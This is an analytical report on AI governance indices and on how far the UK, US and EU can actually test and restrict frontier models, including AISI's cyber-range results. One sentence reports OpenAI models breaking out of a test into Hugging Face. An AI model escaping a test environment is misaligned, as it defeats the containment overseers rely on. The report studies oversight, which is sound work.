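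China overtook the United States for first place in the AGILE Index in 2025. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American drop mainly to a more lenient approach to legislation, and cite the repeal of President Biden's order, which lowered the US score on one indicator. The same episode added to Stanford HAI's count of federal regulations, so on this point the AGILE Index more accurately reflects the change in the government's power over developers.

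The findings that Zeng and colleagues report under the effectiveness pillar cover public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, digital inclusion, open models and datasets, and research papers. Open models make access easier for government evaluators, but the other findings have little to do with whether regulators do their jobs. Middle-income countries average 46 on this pillar and high-income countries 43, partly because people in poorer countries tend to be more optimistic about AI. That optimism is not evidence of effective regulation, and optimistic citizens may be less likely to ask for it.

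The makers work at Chinese institutes, including one that belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A national science programme and Beijing's municipal government funded the project. Readers may therefore question China's first place, but the funding doesn't show that the result is wrong, and the same team ranked the United States and the UK ahead of China in its AI safety index.

### The Global Index for AI Safety

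Of the four, *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses safety most directly. It assesses how prepared 40 countries are for problems ranging from malicious use to existential risk, meaning the risk that AI could lead to human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Zeng, Lu and colleagues released it on 7 February 2025, five months before the AGILE Index 2025, and based it on the same framework. Although they give every country a score, they say they don't want to divide countries into "paragons or laggards", and offer the index as a way for countries to recognise their deficiencies and learn from one another.

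| Pillar | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; AI safety incidents | An index from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency; the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks, laboratories and consortiums | A survey of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws; technical and policy frameworks | A survey of public information |
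| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety | A computer science database; patent data |
| International participation | Involvement of government, industry, academia and civil society | Participation in ten declarations, meetings and other initiatives |
| Existential safety | Strategies of government and industry | The makers' assessment of governments; company grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation |

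The United States comes first with 76.0, followed by the UK (74.6), China (72.7), South Korea (70.3), Japan (66.6), Singapore (65.1), Canada (60.1) and France (54.5). The 28 countries from 13th place down all score below 28.

The institutions pillar seems to decide which countries rank highest. The appendix lists bodies in nine countries. Eight of them hold the top eight places, and the other, Argentina, is 13th.

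### The Argentine unit and other institutions

Argentina scores 27.9, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland. It has no marks for international participation, and the appendix lists no Argentine law or framework on AI safety. Argentina does have an entry for the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security (UIAAS, from its Spanish initials).

Argentina's security ministry created the unit in July 2024, through Resolution 710, to use AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. Its tasks include patrolling social media, searching security camera footage with facial recognition, and predicting crimes from past data. None of them involves examining a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Even the web address that the *Global Index for AI Safety* cites for the unit refers, in Spanish, to new tools for combating cybercrime.

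The mistake may come from language, since the Spanish word *seguridad* means both "safety" and "security", as does the Chinese word *anquan*. A researcher looking for national bodies concerned with AI *seguridad* would easily find this one, and would have to read about its tasks to see that it doesn't belong.

Argentina's listed unit most likely adds roughly 9 to 12 points to its score. Denmark and Peru resemble Argentina in having no listed law or framework, no marks for participation and no company with a grade for existential safety. Unlike Argentina, neither has a listed institution, and they score 19.1 and 15.8. Cybersecurity, incidents and research could account for part of the gap. Without the unit, Argentina would be in the last few places.

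The case is more awkward because a police unit that may itself need supervision has raised its country's safety score. Facial recognition and crime prediction are among the government uses of AI that oversight should cover, and the Global Center on AI Governance lists surveillance among the unacceptable uses that governments are failing to prevent.

The other entries are more plausible but very different. France's is an evaluation centre, based on a May 2024 agreement between two national institutes to set up an evaluation programme. China's is a network of organisations. The United States has an institute with an attached consortium. Canada's institute was less than three months old when the index came out. The index describes the method for the whole pillar as "Public Information Survey", without specifying how many points a signed agreement earns compared with a working laboratory.

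The index's account of new institutions also mentions the European Commission's AI Office, which has enforcement powers over developers. The appendix lists only national bodies and omits the office, so it apparently adds nothing to any EU member's score. Argentina's police unit seems to add more to Argentina's score than the AI Office adds to Belgium's, which is 17.1.

### Laws, signatures, papers and incidents

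The makers acknowledge that most of the laws they found are about cybersecurity and information security. China's entry is its Cybersecurity Law, and the UK's is the Online Safety Act, which mainly deals with harmful online content. Several entries are bills, including the American one, a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats. The list omits the EU's AI Act, whose first provisions came into force in 2024. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are far more relevant to frontier oversight than a cybersecurity law is.

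The column for technical and policy frameworks mixes tools with very different purposes, including Inspect, the British platform for testing models, and New Zealand's guide for officials who want to assess an algorithm before using it. Only Inspect helps evaluators test frontier models. The text also contains a small error, as it names New Zealand among nine countries with both laws and frameworks, but the appendix lists no law for New Zealand and lists both for Singapore.

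For international participation, the index counts ten declarations, commitments and meetings. Five involve governments, and two of those concern military AI. The one most clearly linked to testing is the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which eight of the 40 countries attended. A government that signs a summit declaration shows that its ministers know about the subject, and it may feel some pressure to follow up, but it needs no engineers to sign.

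Countries can also earn marks for private initiatives. One of the ten is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that researchers and executives signed as individuals. Russia, Norway and several other countries earn their only mark from it. A signature shows that someone in the country is concerned about extinction from AI, but that person may have no connection with the government.

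In the research pillar, China has 9,521 safety papers and the United States has 9,319, together more than half of the total for the 40 countries. The makers selected papers using keywords and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model, and the topics include privacy and bias as well as dangerous capabilities. As with the Oxford index's measure of human capital, a large pool of researchers doesn't mean that any of them test models for the government. The UK has one of the best-known institutes but 1,772 papers, less than a fifth of China's total.

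Incident counts are the hardest input to interpret. Countries with more exposed safety problems get a lower score. The OECD's monitor recorded 366 incidents in 2022 and 7,979 in 2024, even though the 2024 data stopped in October. Much of that rise must come from wider use of AI and more reporting about it. The monitor draws on news reports, so a country with a busy press will probably have more recorded incidents than one where journalists ignore AI or can't write freely. A government that investigates failures and publishes them could lose points for doing so, even though oversight exists to find failures.

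### A zero for every government

The makers marked the existential safety strategy of all 40 governments as "absent", the clearest negative finding in any of the indices. Most of the other indices track whether documents exist, and the number rises each year, but these makers decided that nothing any government had published was good enough. They don't explain what would have qualified, so it is unclear how far short the UK or the United States fell.

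The finding draws attention to a gap, but it can't be used to rank governments, because they all have the same score. The government's part makes up 60% of the pillar. The other 40% depends on companies and uses the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for existential safety strategy, which were D+ for Anthropic, D for Google DeepMind, D- for OpenAI, and F for xAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The index credits Google DeepMind to the UK. Any points a country has on this pillar therefore come from its companies' plans, and at least 34 of the 40 countries have no graded company.

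A better grade for Anthropic would raise the American score even if the US government had closed its institute. Only 1.4 points separate the United States and the UK, so company grades could plausibly decide which country comes first. An oversight measure should score companies and governments separately, because a government's job is to check the company's plan.

### Where the indices disagree

The table compares seven countries on three of the indices.

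| Country | Democratic values tier, 2026 | Responsible AI score, 2026 | AI safety score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 74.66 | 22.8 |
| France | 2 | 70.32 | 54.5 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 69.58 | 40.2 |
| Japan | 1 | 55.66 | 66.6 |
| Canada | 1 | 55.17 | 60.1 |
| United States | 3 | 53.34 | 76.0 |
| China | 4 | 43.58 | 72.7 |

Norway ranks first in the world on responsible AI but 28th out of 40 on safety. China's rankings are nearly the reverse, and it also ranks first in the AGILE Index. Both sets of rankings can be right, because protecting people from unfair automated decisions and preparing for dangerous models are separate tasks. Someone who wants to show that a government has AI under control can usually find an index that supports this, so any claim based on one index needs to state which task it measures.

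These indices add to the readiness rankings some information on whether a country has an independent agency, whether its AI policies are binding, whether it shows signs of carrying them out, and whether it has set up an AI safety body. The information on safety bodies is the most relevant to frontier models and, given the Argentine case, most needs checking against what each body does.

None of the metrics, themes or pillars described here records a government's access to frontier models, its staff and computing power for testing them, or its authority to delay a release.

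## Do high scores go with the ability to examine frontier models?

Some governments have access to frontier models, people who can test them, or the authority to hold one back. Enough information was public by early December 2026 to check the UK, the United States and the European Union against each of the five parts of oversight capacity. By comparison, Ireland and Denmark have the highest scores in the world on the Governance and Resilience pillars of the Oxford index, but a February 2025 survey listed no AI safety institute in either country.

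### The UK AI Security Institute

On 10 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began four days of tests on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The test used a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI spent five months building the range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

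GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so on all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models had no human help. The result is a limited guide to real attacks because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and the public versions have safeguards. AISI has also tested another company's model on an easier range, reporting in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

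This is strong evidence for three of the five parts: access before release, staff and tools. It also shows that an outside test can corroborate a company's own assessment. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical", its own threshold for cyber capability, and AISI said its results supported that rating.

The evidence for the other two parts is weaker. AISI is "a research organisation" within a government department, according to the web page for its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It relies on OpenAI's cooperation and cannot order a company to delay a launch. It published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model came out. The results did lead to another kind of government action, with the NCSC telling organisations to reassess their resilience to attack.

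Zero Energy also shows how quickly a government's tests can go out of date. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once every new model solves a range, AISI can use it to compare those models only by time and cost, so it must keep building harder ranges.

### The American centre and the voluntary framework

The US government also has a testing body, but its recent work is much harder to follow. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for national security risks such as cyberattacks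 and biological threats.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

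Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

The centre still does some public work. On 24 November, it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from an AI system's help. In October, the company Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Both suggest that technical work continues, but neither replaces the government's own reports on particular systems.

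The centre is only one part of the American arrangement. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set up a voluntary framework that gives the government early access to the most capable models. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

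Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government reportedly approved a broad launch by 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress, although it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Whichever view is right, the episode showed that the US government can keep a frontier model from the public, which is the hardest part of oversight capacity to demonstrate.

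It is less clear that a government test led to the decision. According to the think tank, the process began in April, when Anthropic itself announced what Mythos could do. A government that acts on a developer's warning is exercising power, but it still relies on the developer to give the warning.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that it was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to the UK because its institute tests models built by American companies. The framework did not prevent at least one British test, of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

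The framework also leaves out open models, including leading Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Evaluators can easily get these models, but acting on a bad result is much harder because no government can recall every copy.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Euronews covered the change in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

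Four articles of the AI Act give the office these powers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published on the Chinese business news site Yicai. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and, where necessary, require access to it. Article 93 lets it order corrective measures, which can include taking a model off the market, and Article 101 lets it impose fines.

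Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

On paper, the EU therefore has the legal power and the route to a decision that AISI lacks, but it has had much less time to show that it can use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began. That is enough to examine some models well, but the unit would struggle to examine every important release in depth.

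An incident in July showed how much the office depended on companies for information before its powers began. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August. By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These steps show that the office is using its legal powers, but a request for information is not a test of a model, and they are little evidence of how well the 36 staff could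 run one.

### The three bodies and the five parts

| Part of oversight capacity | UK | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand information | None for AISI; developers cooperate voluntarily | Voluntary framework | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Access to models, including before release | Shown in November 2026, but voluntary | Voluntary agreements with major developers | Power to require access |
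| Staff able to test them | Shown by published tests | A small centre with no permanent leader and few recent public results | 36 in the evaluation unit in July 2026 |
| Computing power and tools | Its own cyber ranges | Classified benchmarks under the June order | Little public evidence |
| A route from a finding to a decision | Advice to organisations; no power over releases | Export controls and requests to limit launches, with disputed legal authority | Corrective measures and fines |

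None of the three has clearly shown all five parts. The UK is strongest on testing, the EU on legal power, and the United States on stopping a release in practice. Anyone combining these into a single score would have to decide how much testing skill makes up for missing powers, which is the problem of compensation again.

### The scores of Ireland and Denmark

Neither country does well on the *Global Index for AI Safety*, but the Oxford scores look very different. Ireland has marks for three of the index's ten international activities, but only one of those marks is for something its government did, which was to sign the declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023.

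| Country | National AI safety institution, February 2025 | Oxford index pillar scores, 2025 | Global Index for AI Safety, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Governance 92.27; Resilience 83.30 | 74.6 (2nd of 40) |
| United States | Yes | Governance 82.50; Resilience 78.28 | 76.0 (1st) |
| Ireland | None listed | Governance 94.57 (highest in the world) | 22.4 (29th) |
| Denmark | None listed | Resilience 90.01 (highest in the world) | 19.1 (37th) |

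Ireland scores 2.3 points higher than the UK on Oxford's Governance pillar, and Denmark scores 6.7 points higher than the UK on Resilience. The United States trails by about 12 points in each case. Denmark also beats the United States on Governance, since its average across the two pillars is higher than the UK's. If the pillars measured the ability to examine frontier models, the UK should score well above both Ireland and Denmark.

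The Global Index for AI Safety ranks the four countries in the expected order. But one of its pillars covers safety institutions, so countries with an institute score higher partly because having one earns points.

### Possible explanations

The mismatch could have innocent causes, and some of them are convincing.

The safety index came out in February 2025 and the corrected Oxford scores in January 2026, while the EU's enforcement powers and the Zero Energy test came later in 2026. Ireland or Denmark may have set up an institute since February 2025. On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create one, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. The American score of 76.0 also predates the centre's troubles this year.

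However, the UK institute had existed for two years and was already testing models when Oxford Insights published its scores, so the dates don't explain the Oxford result.

The Oxford pillars, as Iida and colleagues define them, cover much more than frontier models. Denmark may deserve its 90.01 if its government is better than others at helping workers through economic change and managing the other effects of AI. This explanation is probably the most important. If it is right, Oxford Insights did not make a mistake, but the score does not measure how well Denmark could examine GPT-6.2 Astra.

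Ireland and Denmark are EU members, so the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models on their behalf. This is a serious objection to counting them as having no oversight. A country of six million people might reasonably prefer a share in one well-staffed European office to a tiny institute of its own. The Commission could also order the developer of a dangerous model sold in Ireland or Denmark to act, a power AISI doesn't have in the UK.

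But the office serves all 27 members, so, like the shared rules, it can't explain the differences between their scores. Its enforcement powers also began after Oxford Insights had published the scores, so at most, members could have earned credit for the law itself, for plans, or for the EU's membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

National administration matters more for other parts of the AI Act. Member states supervise most high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which national contact point would handle market supervision, though the deadline was August 2025, according to 高. An index could usefully record which governments had met that deadline, but this would measure regulation of AI in the economy, since the Commission handles the frontier developers.

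Germany's decision suggests that at least one member wants national capacity as well. That doesn't necessarily mean Germany thinks the AI Office is failing. The decision came from a security body, and a government may want to test for military or intelligence risks that it would rather not discuss with the other 26 members.

**General state capacity.** Ireland and Denmark are rich countries with effective governments. They can write good rules, collect data and hire specialists, abilities that raise scores on many indices. The same abilities would help a government build a testing body, so a high score may be a fair sign of potential. The UK set up its institute in November 2023, and three years later it was testing unreleased models on ranges it had designed.

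However, a country with potential may still be far from able to test the next model. The United States has far more money and AI expertise than the UK, but it gives its centre one-eighth as much funding as the UK gives AISI. That gap comes from political choices, which a measure of general state capacity won't detect.

### If the UK had never founded its institute

Another way to test an index is to ask how much the UK's score would change if AISI did not exist. This can be roughly estimated from each index's method.

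The institute probably raises the UK's Resilience score on the Oxford index, but by an unknown amount. A generous assumption is 13 points, which equals Kenya's lead over the next country in its region. Resilience has an inferred weight of 10%, so if the UK lost those 13 points, its total would fall by 1.3 points, from 77.75 to 76.45. It would drop from 3rd to 6th, still ahead of 189 others.

The UK's score in the Global Index for AI Safety would fall more. The UK would lose points for the institute, for its testing platform, Inspect, and for attending the first meeting of the international network. A loss of 12 points, the most that Argentina's police unit seems to have added to Argentina's score, would leave the UK 6th with 62.6. A loss of 20 points would leave it 7th. The UK might keep some of its points for institutions, since the index also lists another British body, the Laboratory for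 AI Security Research.

| Index | UK's published position | Likely position without the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford index, 2025 | 3rd of 195 | 3rd to 6th |
| Global Index for AI Safety, 2025 | 2nd of 40 | About 6th or 7th |
| Vibrancy Tool, 2023 data | 3rd of 36 | 3rd |
| AI and Democratic Values index, 2026 | Top tier | Probably top tier |

The last two indices have no indicator for such a body. The UK might lose a few of the mentions of AI in Parliament that the Vibrancy Tool counts, but the effect on its score would be tiny. Its score in the OECD's survey of digital government would hardly change either.

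A British government that had never tested a frontier model would score almost as high on most indices as the one that ran Zero Energy. The safety index is the exception, because it records whether a body like AISI exists. If ministers kept AISI open but cut its staff to five, the UK could keep all of its points.

### How much four countries can show

The comparison rests on very few cases. Two ranked countries, the UK and the United States, have a body with a record of testing frontier models, and the American record has become hard to check. The EU, the third case, isn't in the Oxford ranking. Ireland and Denmark are in the table because each ranks first on a pillar, so they are the strongest counterexamples available rather than a random sample of countries without an institute.

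These two examples show that a high score doesn't guarantee the ability to test frontier models, but they can't show whether high-scoring countries are more likely to have it. A wider but cruder check is to compare the safety index with the 2025 Oxford ranking. Leaving out Argentina, the index lists national institutions in eight countries, and at least seven of them are in the Oxford top 12: the United States, France, the UK, South Korea, Singapore, China and Canada. The Netherlands, Germany, Australia and Denmark are also in the top 12, but the index lists no institution for them.

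Countries with high overall scores tend to have safety institutions. A very low Oxford rank is a reasonable sign that a government can't test frontier models, though most people would have guessed that from the country's income. The rank is little help among the leading countries. The Netherlands ranks 4th with no listed institution, between the UK and South Korea, which both have one.

Even this check depends on a list that includes both a signed French agreement and a British institute with engineers. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada would be worth adding to the comparison, but only after someone looks up which models each country's institute has tested, when it got access, and what its government did with the results.

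## What can the rankings be cited for, and could a better index be built?

Governments and newspapers usually cite readiness rankings as proof that a country is doing well or badly with AI, and seldom as evidence about frontier models. Reactions to the 2025 Oxford index show how much such claims can differ from the scores.

### How governments and newspapers used the 2025 ranking

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, in *+14 spots in a year* (2025), announced that the country had climbed to 40th out of 195. The corrected table puts it 41st, so the rise is about as large as the ministry thought, although part of it may come from the new method. The ministry also called Ukraine one of the top ten "AI developers" in Eastern Europe, but the index ranks governments, and a government can rank high in a country that develops little AI. It reported "99.63%" for the digitalisation of government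 services and "92.25%" for legislation aligned with international standards, while the corrected table gives Ukraine 80.24 on Public Sector Adoption and 83.00 on Governance. The ministry may have taken its figures from smaller groups of indicators within those pillars, but they would still be points on a scale that Oxford Insights designed, so a score of 92.25 doesn't mean that 92.25% of a country's laws meet a standard.

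*Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index* (Chea, 2026) reports that Cambodia's telecommunications ministry presented the country's rise from 145th to 118th as "remarkable progress". As evidence, the ministry listed a research centre for AI in education, a report on AI ethics, several AI tools, and drafts of a national AI strategy and of laws on data protection and cybersecurity. The index covers this kind of work, so the explanation is plausible. But because the index was redesigned, nobody can tell from the ranking how many of the 27 places Cambodia gained through its own progress.

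Egypt's claim fits the index better. Middle East AI News reported that the communications minister, Amr Talaat, credited the country's rise to a policy framework that included a second national AI strategy. Policy Capacity measures that, and Egypt has the maximum score. The outlet also counted Egypt among only four countries in its regional top ten whose total score had risen since 2024, but that comparison means little because the two totals come from different formulas.

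Saudi Arabia ranks first in the Middle East and North Africa, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) reported. But the scores contradict the headline's narrower claim about government AI services. On Public Sector Adoption, the pillar closest to those services, the United Arab Emirates scores 97.27 and Saudi Arabia 88.62.

The Asia Business Daily cited South Korea's 8th place in the uncorrected ranking as a reason to shift national strategy from plans and vision to infrastructure and execution. It acknowledged that Oxford Insights had significantly revised its framework, but still wrote that South Korea had "dropped" to 30th on Public Sector Adoption, a pillar that did not exist the year before. A rank of 30th also sounds worse than it is, because matching Bahrain, which came 15th on that pillar, would have raised South Korea's total by only about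 0.6 points.

Critics of a government can use a low rank in the same way. Nasha Niva's *Worst in Europe. Belarus among outsiders in the global AI ranking* described the Governance pillar as "a system of oversight mechanisms" for the responsible and safe use of AI. Belarus is the lowest-ranked European country, at 121st, but the description overstates what the pillar covers, much as CADE's summary overstated what the whole index covers.

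### What a government can gain by publishing documents

A higher rank brings good publicity, and for some governments it is an official goal. According to Levy Yeyati, the goals of a Saudi strategy for data and AI include ranking among the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and in the top ten of an open data index. Rankings also appear in policy documents. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy* (2025) has a table of the country's results in the Oxford index, according to its contents list. Iida and colleagues then listed the strategy among the region's advances in the index's 2025 edition.

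Cambodia shows how far a country could rise in the rankings by adopting a strategy. Its total is about 33.9, using weights inferred from the published results. If it adopted its draft strategy and its Policy Capacity score rose from 19.5 to 53.5, the same as Ghana and Zambia, it would gain 3.4 points and move from 118th to 108th, assuming no other country changed. To gain as much from its planned data centre and Khmer language model, it would have to raise its AI Infrastructure score from 32.8 to 46.4, roughly Paraguay's level, and building that infrastructure would cost much more than adopting a strategy.

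Strategies can still be useful. A ministry may need one before it can ask for a budget, and citizens can hold a government to a published plan. The incentive becomes a problem when a government produces nothing beyond the strategy. Levy Yeyati describes governments that "invest for the index", such as Latin American countries that published strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in rankings like Oxford's but set aside almost no money for those strategies. He calls this evidence anecdotal. He also attributes the Emirates' AI ministries and recruitment of foreign talent partly to rankings, but that motive is hard to separate from a wish to build an AI industry. He states in his working paper of November 2025 that "perverse incentives are real", but the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026, states only that flaws in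 the indices "might" encourage such behaviour.

There is stronger evidence that an older ranking, the World Bank's Doing Business index, influenced governments. It ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), the political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments changed their rules in response to the public ranking, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do so. India worked across several agencies for years to improve its position. The index therefore gave the World Bank influence over regulation that it had no formal mandate to direct.

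That influence also created a reason to interfere with the data. The World Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021, after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. With correct data, China would have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. WilmerHale, the law firm the bank hired to investigate, reported that the bank's leaders had pressured staff over China's score while the bank was seeking support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive when China's data were changed, disputed the findings. WilmerHale also raised concerns about the bank selling advice to governments it ranked.

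### Oxford Insights and the governments it advises

Oxford Insights also advises governments that it ranks. Its clients include Bulgaria's Ministry of e-Government, the Government of Kenya and several British departments. Bulgaria ranks 59th, Kenya 68th and the UK 3rd.

The company is open about its work for governments in general terms. In the index report, its chief executive calls it "a privilege" to have supported many governments in their work on AI, but doesn't name them. Neither that note nor the account of the framework describes a rule separating consulting from scoring. Two of the six members of the index's advisory council also have roles in national AI programmes, one in Bangladesh and one in Singapore. They know the subject well, and their role on the council may not extend to scores.

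There is no evidence that a client has received a better score than it deserved. The scale is also different, since the World Bank's leaders were dealing with a major shareholder and Oxford Insights is a small consultancy. But the conflict of interest is similar. Oxford Insights sells advice on AI strategy and publishes a ranking that awards points for having an AI strategy, and a government that has hired it may know better than others what evidence to submit.

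Oxford Insights could reduce the problem cheaply by publishing a list of its government clients next to the scores and having staff who don't work with those clients assess them. An outside audit, like the one the European Commission carries out for the Global Innovation Index, would give readers more assurance.

### In defence of the indices

The makers of the readiness indices never claimed to measure scrutiny of frontier models, which is a good answer to the charge that they fail to do so. Two of the indices have other, reasonable aims. Oxford Insights asks how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, told a summit in India in February 2026 that the OECD.AI Index helps policymakers assess their progress in implementing the OECD's Recommendation on AI, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General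 India AI Impact* (2026).

Wide coverage also limits what the makers can collect. With 69 indicators for each of 195 countries, the Oxford index needs about 13,500 values, and the report credits 15 researchers. They can take many of those values from international datasets and look up others online, but they can't visit 195 governments to find out who understands model evaluation. Oxford Insights could do that for ten countries, but it would then leave out most of the governments for which the index is useful.

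Most of those governments also have no frontier developer to supervise. An official in Zambia can learn something useful from the Oxford index about whether the country's data infrastructure is keeping up with its neighbours', but would have no use for an indicator of pre-release testing.

This defence works best for the overall scores and is weaker for the Resilience pillar, which partly covers new security threats. A reader could fairly expect a country with a top score to be good at monitoring those threats. The makers also encourage wide use of their rankings. Iida and colleagues call the index "an authoritative reference" and note that governments, UNESCO and the G20 use it as a benchmark. A short statement on the results page that the index doesn't assess a government's ability to test advanced models would be easy to add and would prevent some of the misreadings.

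### Which conclusions the rankings support

The table sorts three typical claims by how well the Oxford index supports them.

| Support | Example sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "Estonia's government is far ahead of Cambodia's in digital public services and the use of AI." | Estonia scores 99.63 on Public Sector Adoption and Cambodia 36.25, a gap too large for small errors to explain. |
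| Weak | "Cambodia's rise of 27 places shows that its government became much better prepared for AI in 2025." | The method changed between the two editions. |
| Unsupported | "Ireland has the world's highest Governance score, so it can tell whether a new frontier model is dangerous." | The pillar's definition doesn't cover tests of frontier models. |

The rankings can usually be cited for large gaps on a named pillar, as long as the pillar measures what the claim is about. They can also be cited for the United States' overall lead, since it stays first whichever pillar is left out. They are weak evidence for differences between neighbouring ranks and for why a country moved. Egypt's minister is probably right to credit the national strategy for the country's rank, but the index is much weaker evidence that the strategy has improved public services.

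A quick way to check whether a score supports a claim is to imagine that the claim is false and ask whether the score would change, as with the UK without AISI. Estonia's Public Sector Adoption score would be lower if its digital services were poor, but Ireland's Governance score would most likely stay the same if nobody in its government could examine a frontier model.

Indices built around rights or safety need the same check. It is fair to cite the Global Index on Responsible AI for the claim that Norway has strong government commitments on responsible AI. The Global Index for AI Safety is poor support for the claim that Argentina is better prepared for dangerous AI than Switzerland, because Argentina's points depend partly on a police unit.

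### Starting from the outcome

GAO's framework for comparing countries' AI competitiveness shows one way to design a better index. Analysts first choose a target outcome, then find indicators for it, analyse the data and develop policy options. Most readiness indices instead start with a broad concept and collect indicators under it. In GAO's example, analysts rank countries by their ability to influence global AI standards. That ranking would apply only to standards, so it should not be cited as a measure of general AI readiness.

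GAO also separates "drivers", the actions or conditions that help bring about an outcome, from "signals", which show progress towards it. For oversight, the outcome could be that a government finds a dangerous ability in a frontier model before release and acts on it in time. Legal powers, staff and computing power would be drivers, while completed tests and the decisions that followed would be signals. Nearly everything the existing indices record about AI governance is a driver, often one only distantly connected to the outcome.

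GAO designed its framework to help the United States compete, so analysts who applied it without changing the goal might judge a safety rule by its effect on American companies. The framework also lets analysts choose the outcome and the indicators, so two teams could both claim to rank oversight capacity and still order countries differently. A new index would have to use one outcome and one set of indicators for every country.

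### Four possible indicators of oversight capacity

| Possible indicator | What the makers would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of new models | The share of frontier models that government evaluators tested before release | A brief test counts as much as a thorough one |
| Use of legal powers | Formal demands for information or access, and how many of them developers met | Few demands may mean that developers cooperate |
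| Blind test of evaluators | Whether a team finds a dangerous ability that the organisers have hidden in a model | Governments may refuse to take part or to publish the result |
| Speed of decision | How long officials take to act on an alarming result in an exercise | An exercise is easier than a dispute with a real company |

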